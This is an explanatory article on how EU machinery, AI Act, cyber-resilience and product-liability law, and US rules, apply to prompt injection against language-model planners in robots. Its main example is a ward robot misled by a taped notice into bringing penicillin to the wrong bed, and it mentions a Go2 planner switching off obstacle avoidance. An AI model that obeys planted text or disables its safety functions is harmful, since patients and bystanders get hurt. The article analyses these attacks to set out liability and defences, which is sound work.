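Other parts of the advice suit a power station better than a robot. According to CISA and its partners, language models typically work in an organisation's business network, perhaps on data exported from the equipment. The agencies recommend sending data out to the AI without giving it a lasting connection back to the equipment. The ward robot's planner can't work that way, because its output has to reach the wheels and the arm.

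The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure. A hospital can still follow its buying advice, which is to have the supplier disclose how the product uses AI, report any sign that the AI can act inappropriately, and let the operator switch AI features off. The NSA (2025), which co-wrote the guidance, encouraged operators in its announcement to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

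### What binds in the European Union, and from when

The European rules have several starting dates, and an amendment in 2026 changed some of them:

| Rule | What it requires in relation to attacks | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injuries from defective products, including insecure software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts | 20 January 2027 |
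| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and repair of weaknesses in connected products | 11 December 2027 in full |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resistance of high-risk AI to attacks, applied directly to medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI rules within the Machinery Regulation | Protection consistent with the AI Act's | By 2 August 2028 |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French account of the changes, reports that the regulation's start date had not changed as of August 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that machinery placed on the EU market before the regulation starts to apply must comply with the 2006 directive.

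Some of the regulation's requirements address attacks described earlier. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules of safety functions in ways that could create a hazard. A robot sold under this rule could not let its planner turn off obstacle avoidance, as the Go2 did, if that could endanger somebody.

The section called "Protection against corruption" fits prompt injection less well. Software and data critical for compliance must be protected against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software. An attacker's notice on a wall changes neither the model nor any other software, so the robot could record every software change and still have no trace of the attack. To record the attack, the maker also has to log the planner's input. The separate rule on malicious attempts covers the notice better because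 it concerns what the control system can withstand, whether or not anyone has altered its software.

Another rule forbids the control system of an autonomous machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" to cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". The regulation's 38 definitions don't include "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a language model that stops learning before it ships isn't covered. If the rule does apply, what it forbids depends on how the maker describes the task. For example, a delivery to the wrong bed goes beyond the task "deliver each box to the patient named on the signed list", but not beyond "deliver boxes on the ward".

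Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Since July 2026, the article no longer applies directly to machinery, because an amending regulation known as the omnibus moved machinery to a list of products for which only a few provisions of the Act apply. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the new wording.

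The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), instead requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a new ward robot must meet the general rule on malicious attempts, but no detailed rule covers attacks on its model. EUROGIP notes that the effect of this change depends on what the Commission writes. If the robot counts as a medical device, which depends on the purpose its maker gives it, Article 15 still applies directly, from 2 August 2028 according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

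A well-designed robot might also avoid the new requirements. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the product needs outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of machines in which machine learning performs safety functions. If the maker wires the scanner to the brakes and gives the planner no safety function, it can argue that the planner isn't high-risk.

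The omnibus partly addresses this by counting AI as a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. But it is unclear whether a hijack is a malfunction, since the model computes its output as usual. The condition about outside assessment also remains. The rules on attacks may therefore not cover a planner that can't make its machine run anyone over but can make it bring the wrong medicine.

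Connected machines also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The date in the table comes from *EU Machinery Regulation*, a page by the certification company Nemko. Based on the maker's risk assessment, the Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this might exclude any robot with a language model, because such models are widely known to be open to hijacking. A maker would probably reply that the weakness isn't exploitable in its product because limits outside the model stop an attacker from achieving anything. That reply would be convincing for attacks on the robot's speed, but much less so for attacks on a planner that chooses the bed.

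### Who pays when the attacker can't be found

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. If a defect and an outsider's act together cause the injury, the outsider's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim.

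This matters for the patient in bed 12, because the visitor who taped up the notice may have left long ago. If the patient gets the penicillin meant for bed 14 and falls ill, she can claim against the robot's maker. The maker may have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence. The defence is of almost no use for prompt injection, which has had a name since 2022.

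A court decides whether a robot is defective by asking whether it was as safe as the law requires or as people are entitled to expect, so a known weakness is not automatically a defect. Suppose the same notice misleads two robots with the same planner, but one has a medicine box that opens only for the matching wristband, so it hurts nobody. A court could well find the other robot defective, because its maker knew of the danger and left out an affordable barrier.

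Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing shortly before the omnibus passed, says makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards appear. According to the firm, they must also take the state of science and technology into account to avoid liability. A robot maker would therefore need to follow the research on planted signs as well as the standards.

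### The model's supplier and the robot's maker

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer is whoever sells the machine under its own name or builds it for its own use. The ward robot's maker is therefore responsible for a planner that it probably bought from another company and can't inspect. The maker understands the wheels and the arm, but the model's supplier knows how the model was trained and which attacks succeeded in testing.

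Article 25 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information, access and help it needs. The omnibus does not instruct the Commission to carry this article over into machinery law, so a robot maker will have to negotiate for the same help. A small company has little leverage over Google or OpenAI.

Suppliers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, and the National Law Review notes that the omnibus did not postpone the rules for such models. But many openly licensed models, which a hospital might prefer for privacy, are exempt from the documentation requirement.

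Changes to the model after the sale make the division even less clear. A supplier that retrains its model against a new attack improves security, but also replaces the planner that the robot's maker assessed. A hospital that runs its own model might switch to a cheaper one. That could make the robot much easier to misuse, because the planners in Chepuri and Srivastava's trials differed widely in how often they followed planted changes.

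The hospital would then take on the manufacturer's duties only if it made a "substantial modification". The regulation's definition includes digital changes that the manufacturer didn't plan and that increase a risk, but only if they make new guards, protective devices or measures for stability and strength necessary. Replacing the model might not meet that condition, even though the model is the part that an attacker can most easily influence. If the patient sues under the new liability directive, she can in principle claim compensation from the robot's maker or from the supplier of a defective component, leaving them to divide the cost between themselves.

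### Robot standards and the missing test

ISO revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new version incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. It excludes healthcare robots and service robots used among the public, so it does not cover the ward robot. ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, is more relevant but predates the use of language models in robots. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for humanoids and other machines that have to balance actively.

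None of these standards provides an accepted test of whether a planted sign can redirect a planner. According to Nemko, prEN 50742, a European standard on protection against corruption, was still in development. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI yet existed under the Machinery Regulation, although the essential requirements apply in full without them. CISA and its partners found that international AI standards were mostly written for office and business computing.

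An assessor can check the ward robot's stopping distance with a tape measure. To judge whether its planner withstands foreseeable malicious attempts, she would have to choose which attacks to run, how many tries to allow and what success rate to accept. The number of tries alone can change the result tenfold, as it did for Claude Opus 5. The bands in IEC 61508 don't help, because an attack success rate doesn't fit into them. Two careful assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same robot.

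### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the Machinery Regulation. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Public knowledge of prompt injection helps make it a recognised hazard. This duty protects the nurses but not the patients, who would mostly rely on state liability law. Courts applying that law often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

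The maker of a robot that is a medical device connected to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the robot is sold. CISA's guidance creates no duties of its own, but a claimant's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what the industry knew.

### Whether existing machine law is enough

The argument for relying on machine law is that it regulates hazards whatever their cause. Under the Machinery Regulation, a control system's faults and logic errors must not lead to hazardous situations. A maker can meet this requirement by assuming that an attacker controls the planner and using separate controls to limit the machine's speed, force and movement. No one then needs to measure how easily an attacker can hijack the model, so the lack of an accepted test matters much less. On this view, an additional AI law would mostly add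 paperwork.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the AI Act more generally, arguing that it demands too much of high-risk AI systems and that the omnibus postponed the problem without really solving it.

EU lawmakers moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach to avoid overlapping rules, but ordered the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law. The omnibus lists unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the risks specific to AI, which the Act's requirements address in addition to product law.

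Machine law is least reliable as a safeguard when a machine moves exactly as it should but does the wrong thing. The regulation's general safety requirements cover moving parts, heat, noise, lasers and lightning, but none specifically covers bringing a safe object to the wrong person. The rule on malicious attempts might cover such a delivery if a court reads "hazardous situation" broadly. The regulation also excludes cars, aircraft and many household appliances, which fall under other product laws. The same planner could therefore face different rules in a hospital, a car and a kitchen, although a planted sentence works in much the same way in all three.

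Machine law looks adequate for collisions and crushing if makers and assessors take the possibility of a hijacked planner seriously. For medicines, keys and other things that are dangerous in the wrong hands, it could also require the maker to list every action the planner can call and show, for each, what prevents harm when an attacker chooses it. The Commission could include this duty in the requirements due by August 2028, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Requiring a model that nobody can hijack would not be useful, because no supplier can deliver one.
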